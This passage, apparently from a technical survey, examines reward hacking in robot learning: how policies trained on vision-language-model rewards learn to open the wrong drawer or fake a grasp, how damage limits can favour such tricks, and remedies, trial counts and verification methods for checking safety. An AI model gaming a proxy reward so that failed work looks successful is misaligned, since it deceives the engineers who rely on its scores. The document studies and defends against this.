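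For one of their starting policies, the average Robometer score was 0.63 for successes, 0.70 for wrong drawers and, by arithmetic, about 0.13 for other failures. If every run of a given kind had exactly its average score, the formula would give these results:

| k | Success | Wrong drawer | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.0% | 16.6% | 60.4% |
| 2 | 35.7% | 29.7% | 34.6% |
| 10 | 40.5% | 58.8% | 0.7% |
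| 30 | 14.5% | 85.5% | 0.0% |

At first, training replaces idle failures with both successes and wrong-drawer outcomes. Once no idle failures remain, the score can rise only if wrong-drawer outcomes replace successes. The true success rate then collapses while the proxy score keeps rising, so a check at k = 2 would be falsely reassuring.

Real runs vary in score, and actual training from this policy was milder, with success up by 8.4 points and wrong drawers up by 3.8. But the collapse occurred in a restricted version of the task, where the policy could choose only among 24 fixed patterns of random noise that determine its movements. With one of the two training algorithms, wrong drawers became the most common outcome and success fell in both runs. Skalse and colleagues describe earlier work that found the same pattern, with the true reward sometimes dropping suddenly. They also cite a study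 that built flawed proxies by hand for nine settings and found reward hacking in five.

### How well cameras judge success

Robometer is not unusually bad. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, asked 22 vision-language models to rate 2,831 robot videos on a scale from 1 to 5, and no model did well on every kind of task. The best was the team's own, with an average error of 0.67 points. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind had trained for robotics, was off by 0.91. The team then used both as rewards for training a real arm, with 20 trials for each figure:

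| Source of the reward | Moved a toy monkey onto a towel | Opened a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Human judge | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

So a quarter of a point in average error went with a large difference in what the robot learned. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may judge better.

A low average error can still hide a specific weakness. Lee and colleagues trained their model on successful videos paired with instructions that the robot had not carried out, which should teach it to detect a wrong object. But when Luo and colleagues used the model in the drawer task, it gave successes and attempts on the wrong drawer the same average score, 0.95 out of 1. Training a policy on those scores raised the rate of wrong-drawer attempts by 11.6 points and the success rate by only 5.9.

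In other tests the reward failed completely. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a robot that had to assemble a nut, with a vision-language model judging its success. The predicted reward rose throughout training because the model kept reporting successes that had not happened, and the robot never completed the task. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) also finds that paraphrasing the instruction can change the reward for the same movement.

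### How a damage limit can favour a trick

A limit on damage might seem to offer some protection against gaming, since it restricts what the policy can do. Suppose that an arm can either pick up an object or, like the gripper of 2017, only look as if it had:

| Policy | Proxy score | True value | Chance of damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| Trick | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

If the limit is 0.10, both policies qualify, and the engineers choose the one without the trick because its proxy score is higher. If the limit is 0.05, only the policy that uses the trick qualifies, which leaves the robot safer but nearly useless.

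With these two policies, training on the true reward would also lead to the trick. But the engineers would see a value of 0.10, realise that the limit had ruled out all useful work, and redesign the gripper or accept more damage. With the proxy, they see 0.85, so the robot appears to have become much safer with almost no loss in performance. If there is also a slow policy that actually does the task, with a proxy score and true value of 0.70 and a damage rate of 0.04, training on the true reward leads to that policy at the limit of 0.05, while training on the proxy still leads to the trick.

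The other ways of combining the signals have the same weakness. A strict ranking with robot safety first selects the trick over both honest policies. For the two policies in the table, a weighted sum selects the trick whenever the weight on damage exceeds 0.05/0.07, or about 0.71. If the sum used the true value instead of the proxy, the weight would have to exceed 11.4 to select the trick. A random choice between the two policies that meets the limit of 0.05 on average uses the honest policy 57 per cent of the time, for a proxy score of 0.88 and a true value of 0.56.

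Faking a task often puts less strain on a robot than doing it. A gripper that hovers in front of a camera carries no load and hits nothing. Setting the damage limit below the acceptable rate, as a safety margin, therefore makes faking more likely. In this example, lowering the limit from 0.10 to 0.05 causes the policy to fake the task.

This argument uses invented numbers, and Luo and colleagues set no damage limit in their experiments. Some tricks could also damage the robot. Skalse and colleagues mention a simulated running robot that learned to cartwheel so fast that it broke the simulator, and a limit on impacts would rule that out. Pulling the wrong drawer probably strains an arm about as much as pulling the right one, so a limit would make little difference there. A damage limit therefore removes only the violent tricks, and it may also remove the intended behaviour that would have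 scored higher than the gentle ones.

### Remedies and their limits

**Fresh human labels** correct a reward as the policy moves into behaviour that the first judges never saw. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. Their method therefore includes collecting comparisons throughout training. This works only if people can recognise when the policy is gaming the reward. More labels from the same camera angle would have given the hovering gripper more approval, and a better view solved that problem. Labelling also takes a lot of work, since a single training run in the drawer task contained 5,040 attempts.

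**Several reward models** help when they make different mistakes. Christiano and colleagues averaged a group of networks and showed people the clips on which the networks disagreed most, although choosing clips this way made the results worse in some tasks. Networks that make the same mistake will not disagree about it. Robometer and RoboReward come from different teams, but both scored runs with the wrong drawer well above the average run. Luo and colleagues trained on each model separately, but even using the lower of the two scores would probably have favoured the wrong drawer over a run that failed because the robot did nothing.

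**Staying close to a trusted policy** corresponds to keeping k small. In the calculation above, the share of wrong drawers rose from 17 to 30 per cent even at k = 2. In the real training runs, the share grew with distance from the starting policy at every checkpoint. Policies trained on harmless rewards ended up about as far away, so no limit on distance would have allowed the good changes while blocking the bad ones. The method is more useful when the trusted policy almost never performs the trick, because a starting share of 0.1 per cent would only about double at k = 2.

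**Capping the proxy** removes any extra reward for scores above a chosen level. With drawer scores capped at 0.63, successes and wrong drawers tie, and the formula no longer leads to a collapse. As k grows, success settles at 58 per cent and wrong drawers at 42, so the cap prevents the worst outcome but still more than doubles the errors. Capping also combines badly with robot safety, because a cap of 0.85 makes the honest policy and the trick tie, and then any weight on damage, however small, makes the trick score higher. The smoothing term that Nayak and colleagues used is loosely similar, but it penalizes large rewards instead of capping them. It worked well, but they didn't test it against a known trick.

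A stricter pass mark is an easier option. *VLAW* (2026) found that a vision-language model asked for a plain yes or no reported success too often, and that accepting only answers with more than 80 per cent confidence greatly reduced false successes. This helps with doubtful cases, but not with tricks that look convincing. The published training recipe for Robometer counts a run as a success if it scores above 0.6. In the drawer task, 89 per cent of runs with the wrong drawer passed that mark, compared with 73 per cent of real successes.

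Luo and colleagues had the most success when they changed the reward model's input. After each simulated run, they returned every object the instruction didn't name to its original place, rendered the frames again and scored them with Robometer. A run that opened only the wrong drawer now looked as if nothing had happened. Training on this reward raised success by 14 points but barely changed how often the policy opened the wrong drawer. In a second task, stacking a red cube on a block beside a similar decoy, training on the ordinary score had raised wrong stacks from 20 to 69 per cent. With the new score, wrong stacks fell to zero and success rose from 19 to 82 per cent.

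The repair requires a simulator that can move objects back, and it would not detect a gripper that hovers in front of the right object. It also hides side effects. If the robot knocks over a vase on its way to the drawer, the program sets the vase upright before scoring, so the reward needs a separate penalty for breakage, as in the household tests.

The same team proposes a check that engineers can run before training. The starting policy makes a set of attempts, a person or a simulator labels the outcomes, and the engineers compare the average proxy score of each known trick with that of the competing attempts. If the trick scores higher, training will probably make it more common. This prediction was right in all nine studies, and in seven of them the team made it before training. The check took between 120 and 512 attempts, few enough for a person to label by hand, but it finds only tricks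 that the starting policy already performs and that someone has thought to label. For a robot with a damage limit, the comparison should include only attempts that stay within the limit, because a trick that scores lower than honest attempts overall may score higher than the few that stay within the limit.

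## Checking that a trained policy meets its constraint

An engineer who trains a policy with a damage limit still has to check that the finished policy respects the limit. Bharadhwaj (2021), in *Auditing Robot Learning for Safety and Compliance during Deployment*, proposed that people audit learned robots before deployment. The auditors watch short chunks of the robot doing each task and mark each chunk as acceptable or not. A specification sheet then lists the share of acceptable chunks for each task, perhaps 0.87 for one and 0.52 for another, so that buyers know which tasks not to use the robot for.

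Bharadhwaj says the scheme is not yet practical, partly because the auditors would also have to supervise training for hours or days. The sheet also gives each chunk a single mark for both safety and compliance with people's wishes, so the score can't show whether a robot is straining its own joints or handling its user's cup carelessly. The share of acceptable chunks is only one way to express how safe a robot is.

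### Three claims about safety

A constrained Markov decision process limits an average, such as the expected number of unsafe steps per episode. A chance constraint limits the share of episodes that contain any unsafe step. The strictest claim is that no unsafe state can occur, for any starting state and any disturbance within a stated range.

Suppose two walking policies are tested in ten-second episodes at 50 steps a second. The wobbling policy leans past its tilt limit for one step in 10 per cent of episodes. The falling policy spends 50 steps, a full second, on the floor in 0.2 per cent of episodes. Both average 0.1 unsafe steps per episode, so they either both pass or both fail a limit on the average. Under a rule that at most 1 per cent of episodes may be unsafe, the wobbling policy fails and the falling one passes, although a fall is much more likely to crack a hip joint. Neither policy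 satisfies the strictest claim, that no episode is unsafe.

On a specification sheet with one-second chunks, the wobbling policy would score 0.99 and the falling policy at least 0.9996. None of these measures accounts for how much damage an unsafe step does. An owner who cares mainly about falls should therefore define "unsafe" as hitting the floor and set a separate, looser limit for leaning.

### From an average to a probability

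Owners often want to know how likely an episode is to go wrong, while most constrained training works with an average cost. Mestres and colleagues prove a link between the two, which they used for their humanoid. Let u(t) be 1 if the robot is unsafe at step t and 0 otherwise. Let N be the number of steps in an episode and q the largest acceptable share of unsafe episodes. In its simplest form, the cost of a step is

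c(t) = u(t) − q/N

and the constraint keeps the expected total at or below zero. Each step brings a small credit of q/N. Without discounting, the credits add up to q, so the constraint says

E[ u(0) + u(1) + … + u(N−1) ] ≤ q

Every unsafe episode contains at least one unsafe step, so the share of unsafe episodes can't exceed the average number of unsafe steps per episode, which is at most q. For the humanoid, with 500 steps and q = 0.1, this means at most 10 per cent of episodes can be unsafe. The wobbling policy reaches that limit exactly.

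A policy can keep falls below 10 per cent of episodes and still break the constraint. A robot that falls after 100 steps and lies on the floor for the other 400 breaks it if this happens in more than one episode in 4,000. A rule that allowed falls in 10 per cent of episodes would let the robot fall 400 times as often. Ending the episode at the first violation removes this difference.

Discounting weakens the link. With a discount factor γ, the constraint becomes

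E[ u(0) + γ u(1) + … + γ^(N−1) u(N−1) ] ≤ (q/N) (1 + γ + … + γ^(N−1))

The last step has the smallest weight, γ^(N−1). Dividing both sides by it gives every unsafe step a weight of at least 1, so the left side is again at least as large as the share of unsafe episodes:

share of unsafe episodes ≤ q (1 − γ^N) / (N (1 − γ) γ^(N−1))

For 500 steps and a target of 10 per cent, the bound depends heavily on the discount factor:

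| Discount factor | Bound on the share of unsafe episodes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 0.999 | 13% |
| 0.995 | 45% |
| 0.99 | 299% |

At 0.99 the bound is above 100 per cent, which no share can exceed, so it rules nothing out. Mestres and colleagues used 0.99 in every experiment. For their drone, which had 1,000 steps per episode and a target of 5 per cent, the formula gives about 11,500 per cent.

The constraint is a problem as well as the proof. With a discount factor of 0.99, the credits over an episode add up to about 0.020, while an unsafe step eight seconds in counts for 0.018. A robot could therefore leave its safe set once in every episode, at the eight-second mark, and still meet the constraint. An unsafe first step counts in full, so it may happen in only 2 per cent of episodes. The experiments used a somewhat stricter cost, which gave a smaller credit to safe states near the edge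 of the safe set.

Mestres and colleagues point out that a smaller credit restores the guarantee. For the humanoid, the credit would have to be about 30 times smaller, which would allow an unsafe first step in only one episode in 1,500. They kept the discount and the larger credit because discounting worked better in practice. A discount factor of 0.999 would be a reasonable compromise if training stays stable with it.

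The training code may also have been stricter than the formula suggests. It measured the walking robot's cost over 32-step fragments, which can begin anywhere in an episode, so the discount depends on a step's position in its fragment, not in the episode. An unsafe step in the ninth second therefore counts about as much as one in the first. If fragments cover all parts of an episode evenly, the code limits unsafe steps to roughly one in 5,000, or 0.1 per episode, as the undiscounted constraint does. This might help explain why violations were rare, but it doesn't guarantee that they will be.

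### How much a clean record shows

If the proof gives no useful bound, engineers have to measure the failure rate. Checking a finished policy takes far fewer runs than the 1.6 billion per update that the training guarantee required, because nobody has to estimate a gradient. Suppose that the robot fails in a share p of episodes. It then gets through n independent episodes without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that n clean runs leave possible at 95 per cent confidence:

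p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

A robot with a higher failure rate than this would pass the test less than one time in twenty. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the same formula and the results for 20 and 50 runs:

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Most studies test a policy on only 20 to 40 real trials, according to Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. Even if no trial fails, the true failure rate could still be about 14 per cent after 20 trials, or 7 per cent after 40. Showing that the humanoid meets its 10 per cent target would take 29 runs without a failure, or about five minutes of walking. A 1 per cent target would take 299 runs without a failure, or 473 runs with one failure.

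These rates are per episode, and a short episode makes a robot look safer than it is. An eight-hour shift contains 2,880 ten-second episodes, so a robot that fails in 1 per cent of episodes would fail about 29 times in a shift. If the risk is the same at every moment, showing that at most 1 per cent of shifts include a failure takes about 860,000 ten-second episodes without a failure, the same amount of walking as 299 full shifts.

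An average is harder to check than a probability, because a very rare episode can contain a large cost. In a test of 299 runs, the falling policy has a 55 per cent chance of showing no violations, which gives a measured average of zero. Otherwise, the measured average is at least 50/299, or 0.17 unsafe steps per episode, so no such test would come close to the true average of 0.1. A policy that spent all 500 steps on the floor in one episode out of 5,000 would also average 0.1, and ruling out a higher average takes about 15,000 clean runs. This is another reason to end each episode at the first violation, because 29 clean runs are then enough.

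Comparing two policies takes more runs than testing one. *Physical AI* estimates that engineers need about 356 trials of each policy for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 60 and 70 per cent. The same calculation gives about 2,300 trials of each policy for damage rates of 1 and 2 per cent. The survey also describes a test that cuts the number of trials by up to 32 per cent by allowing engineers to stop early.

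### What can go wrong with the count

The formula assumes the runs are independent. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may be correlated because they share a setup or an operator, or because the robot runs continuously. Suppose engineers collect 300 clean runs in ten sessions, but whether the robot falls depends on something that varies only between sessions, such as the floor covering. They then have only ten independent results, and a failure rate of 26 per cent is still possible.

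It also assumes that conditions stay the same. If the floor is wet during one episode in twenty, and the robot falls in a fifth of those, its overall failure rate is 1 per cent. No number of tests on a dry floor would reveal this. As a robot wears, its soles become smooth and its gears loosen, so a failure rate measured on a new robot may be too low for an old one. *Physical AI* notes that a different control rate, or a different amount of past sensor data, changes the system under test. Engineers should therefore start counting again after a software update that changes either.

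Choosing a policy by its test results is a third problem. Suppose training produces twenty versions of a policy, each of which fails in 15 per cent of runs, and the engineers test every version 20 times. Each version has only a 4 per cent chance of passing all 20 tests, but if the tests are independent, there is a 55 per cent chance that at least one version will. The engineers would choose that version and report a failure rate of at most 13.9 per cent, although its true rate is 15 per cent.

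New tests of the chosen version solve this problem. The engineers could also divide the 5 per cent error allowance among the twenty versions, but each version would then need 597 clean runs instead of 299 to show a failure rate below 1 per cent. If the chosen version fails its new tests and the engineers replace it with the runner-up, they need to allow for that choice too, because it is also based on test results.

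### Adding simulated trials

Simulators can produce hundreds of thousands of runs overnight. If 300,000 runs contain no failures, the failure rate in the simulator is almost certainly below 0.001 per cent. But the real robot may still fall often if the simulator's friction or motor delays are wrong, and more simulated runs would not correct that error.

Many teams vary friction, mass and other properties at random during training, as Mestres and colleagues did. *ROBOGATE* (2026) points out that this makes a policy more robust but doesn't show where it still fails. Its system therefore searches a simulator for the boundary between success and failure, running more tests near places where the outcome changes. This finds weak points efficiently, but the share of these tests that fail can't be taken as the policy's overall failure rate, because the search favours difficult conditions.

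Badithela and colleagues use real trials to correct the simulator. They recreate each real scene in simulation, run the same policy in both, and measure the average difference. They then add this difference to the average over a much larger set of simulated scenes:

estimate = simulated average over many scenes + average of (real − simulated) over the paired scenes

Suppose a robot fails in 5 of 50 real scenes, while its simulated copy fails in 2 of the same 50. In 1,000 further simulated scenes, the copy fails 6 per cent of the time. The estimated real failure rate is 0.06 + (5 − 2)/50 = 0.12. The real trials alone would give 0.10, but the copy failed less often in the 50 paired scenes than in the further 1,000, which suggests that the paired scenes were slightly easier than average.

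The method also gives an uncertainty range valid for any number of trials, provided the team draws its scenes independently from the conditions it wants to make a claim about. The policy can be any size, since the method uses only its results. Badithela and colleagues tested the method on robot manipulation, with a policy trained for a single task and with π₀, a large general-purpose model they adapted to several tasks. The method reduced the number of real trials needed by 20 to 25 per cent. They also describe a case where the simulator differed so much from reality that using it gave no benefit.

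Even that saving is doubtful when damage is rare. Suppose neither the robot nor its simulated copy fails in any trial. The real robot might still fail in some scenes where the copy succeeds, and only paired trials can rule this out. Showing that this happens in at most 1 per cent of scenes takes 299 pairs, so the simulator saves no real runs. The simulator is more useful for measuring success rates, where success and failure are both common and it can often predict which scenes are difficult.

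### A safety value for a humanoid's policy

A run without a fall doesn't show how close the robot came to falling. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, trained a network to estimate this for a Unitree G1. Like the safety critic in ShieldVLA, the network predicts how close the robot will come to failure at the worst moment still ahead. But it makes the prediction for one particular policy rather than the best possible one, which is what's needed to check that policy before deployment.

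The sign is also the other way round, so a positive value means danger. On flat ground, the safety signal ℓ is the larger of two numbers:

height: (0.2 − h) / 0.45, where h is the height of the robot's base in metres

tilt: (ψ − 45°) / 45°, where ψ is the angle between the body and the vertical

When the robot stands upright at its default height of 0.65 metres, the height and tilt numbers are both −1. At a height of 0.5 metres and a tilt of 30 degrees, they are −0.67 and −0.33, and ℓ is the larger of the two, −0.33. The safety value V is the highest ℓ from now on, so the robot stays safe if V is at or below zero.

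The usual update for a safety critic looks only one step ahead, so each round of updates carries the effect of a fall back by one step in a recording. Suppose that ℓ is −0.8, −0.6, −0.3 and then 0.2 when the robot falls, and that the network starts with an estimate of −2 everywhere. After one round, the first state has a target of −0.8 and still looks safe. The fall affects that target only after several more rounds, and the network can introduce a new error in each one.

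Chen and colleagues instead look ahead by a random number of steps, n, with

P(n = k) = (1 − λ) λ^(k−1)

This λ sets the look-ahead n and is unrelated to the multiplier in constrained training. The average look-ahead is 1/(1 − λ), which is 100 steps for λ = 0.99 and 2 steps for λ = 0.5. The network's target is the highest ℓ in the next n steps, counting the present one. With probability 0.99^n, the network's own estimate for the state after those steps replaces that value if it is higher. In the example, the first state gets the correct target of 0.2 when n is at least 4, which happens in 97 per cent of draws with λ = 0.99 but only 12.5 per cent with λ = 0.5.

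In theory, the updates converge to a single answer for any fixed λ below 1 because each has a chance of ignoring the network's own estimate. As λ approaches 1, that answer approaches the true worst moment, without the discount that shortens the warning in ShieldVLA.

### Labels from recordings that end

A safety value covers the robot's whole future, but a recording covers only part of it. The team ran 2,048 simulated robots for 1,000 steps and disturbed each one at the start of every episode to produce dangerous situations. For testing, they labeled each state with the highest ℓ in the rest of its recording. If the episode ended safely, they assumed that the robot would have stayed safe forever.

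Chen and colleagues warn that this assumption may not hold and that the labels can be biased. The labels can only overstate safety, because a robot that would have fallen just after the recording ended counts as safe. If the network correctly predicts such a fall, the test counts its prediction as wrong. Training has a similar weakness, since the look-ahead can't extend past the end of the recording.

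The most important error for the robot's safety is calling a state safe when a violation follows. The table gives the share of dangerous states that each method missed in this way. "Direct labels" is a network trained on the labels themselves, which the team treats as a best case:

| Test | λ-Reachability | One-step method | Direct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground, simulated | 0.21% | 49.3% | 0.09% |
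| Slopes and stairs, simulated | 6.5% | 59.7% | 2.7% |
| Balls thrown at the robot, simulated | 6.1% | 60.5% | 2.1% |
| Flat ground, real robot | 20.3% | 45.2% | 19.9% |
| Balls thrown at the robot, real robot | 30.5% | 72.2% | 23.2% |

The long look-ahead clearly helps. But on flat ground, the share of missed dangers rose about a hundredfold from simulation to the real robot. The two tests differ in several ways. The real G1 has fewer joints and a different policy, and its safety signal on flat ground used only tilt. Still, both networks had learned entirely from simulation, and the one trained on direct labels did almost as badly, so a better update rule would probably not close the gap.

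A shorter look-ahead did slightly better for the real robot on flat ground, with 18.8 per cent missed at λ = 0.5. The team attributes this to noise in the robot's own sensors, which makes its distant future hard to predict. The long look-ahead kept its advantage in the ball test, where a motion-capture system tracked the ball's smooth path. A workplace would usually not have a motion-capture system.

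The team also measured how early the warnings came. On the real robot, λ-Reachability warned of a violation for 81 per cent of the time between the push and the violation on flat ground, and 74 per cent with the balls. If the violation comes one second after the push, 81 per cent means 0.81 seconds of warning. That is enough for a deliberate soft fall like the one Meng and colleagues trained, which began on average 0.41 seconds before impact.

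A network that always predicted danger would score perfectly on both measures. It would do badly on the average error in the safety value, which the paper also reports. However, the tables don't include a false-alarm rate, which matters because each false alarm could stop the task or trigger an unnecessary fall. The paper also doesn't give the number of hardware runs. Many states come from the same few falls, so the 20.3 per cent figure is less certain than the large number of states would suggest.

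The network is useful as a monitor, but "V is below zero" is still a prediction. If the network misses a fifth of dangerous states on the real robot, its output can't replace a damage test. Engineers could use it to choose which situations to test, starting with those where V is close to zero.

### Proving that no reachable state is unsafe

Only a proof can establish that no reachable state is unsafe, because tests always leave some states untried. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, state the claim for a robot whose controller is a neural network. The engineer specifies the possible starting states, the size of the disturbances, the unsafe states and a number of steps, T. Let R(t) be the set of all states that the robot could be in at step t. The controller avoids danger if

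R(t) and the unsafe states have nothing in common, for every t from 0 to T

The definition also requires every starting state to lead to a goal. A robot that never leaves its charger would pass the first test but fail this one, so the full definition also covers a small part of what people want.

A computer can't list infinitely many states, so *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, describes reachability analysis as the workable alternative. The program starts with a region containing all the initial states, calculates limits on the network's outputs there, and uses those limits to find a region that must contain every possible next state. It then repeats the calculation from the new region. If none of these regions contains an unsafe state, the controller is safe within the model.

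The regions usually contain states that the robot could never reach, and the excess can grow quickly. Suppose that a robot's lean x starts between −1 and 1 and its controller halves the lean at every step:

next x = x − 0.5x

A program that treats the two terms separately adds a range of −1 to 1 to a range of −0.5 to 0.5 and calculates that the lean could reach 1.5. After another step, the calculated limit is 2.25, although the real lean is now at most 0.25. If leaning past 2 is unsafe, the program can't prove that the robot is safe, even though it is.

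Akinwande and colleagues reduce this excess by analysing the network and the robot's motion together, so that the calculation accounts for how the terms depend on each other. When the result is still too loose, their program splits the problem into smaller cases, for example by dividing a range of states in two or by analysing a neuron separately as active and as inactive. They report large improvements over earlier tools, but say that existing tools can't yet handle the network sizes and motion of real autonomous systems.

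*Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) puts the limit for this kind of analysis at controllers with hundreds of neurons. The simulated flat-ground policy from Chen and colleagues is roughly that size, with 512 hidden neurons. But it receives 123 numbers at every step, and halving the range of each would produce about 10^37 cases. Tools don't need to split every range, but *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) identifies this growth with the number of dimensions as the main weakness of reachability analysis. Tight bounds are also harder to calculate for a walking robot because its motion changes abruptly when its feet strike the floor.

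When a network is too large to verify directly, it may be possible to verify a smaller part of the system instead. The 2025 paper on motion planners takes this approach with networks of millions of neurons. It adds a small controller that keeps the robot close to the planned path, and verifies that controller rather than the network. The large network can then produce any path, and the proof bounds how far the robot might stray from it.

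Another option is to choose a controller that is easier to verify. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) uses controllers that divide their inputs into a finite number of cases and can be converted exactly into a logic circuit. When a proof fails, the method uses the failed analysis to identify which parts of the circuit to change. The paper tests this on several control benchmarks, not on a humanoid.

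Even a complete proof applies only to the model of the robot, so it doesn't cover a real floor that is more slippery than the specified disturbances allow. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) addresses this by estimating, for every state and command, a limit on the average difference between the model and the real system. The limit holds only with a stated probability, and so would a proof that used it. Worn soles or a new floor could make the estimate out of date, as they do for a count of clean runs.

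Requiring a proof that covers a humanoid's whole body is not realistic at present. It makes more sense to require a proof about a small component that can override the policy, such as a filter that limits how fast an arm approaches an obstacle. The owner would still need several hundred real runs to find out how often the robot falls.
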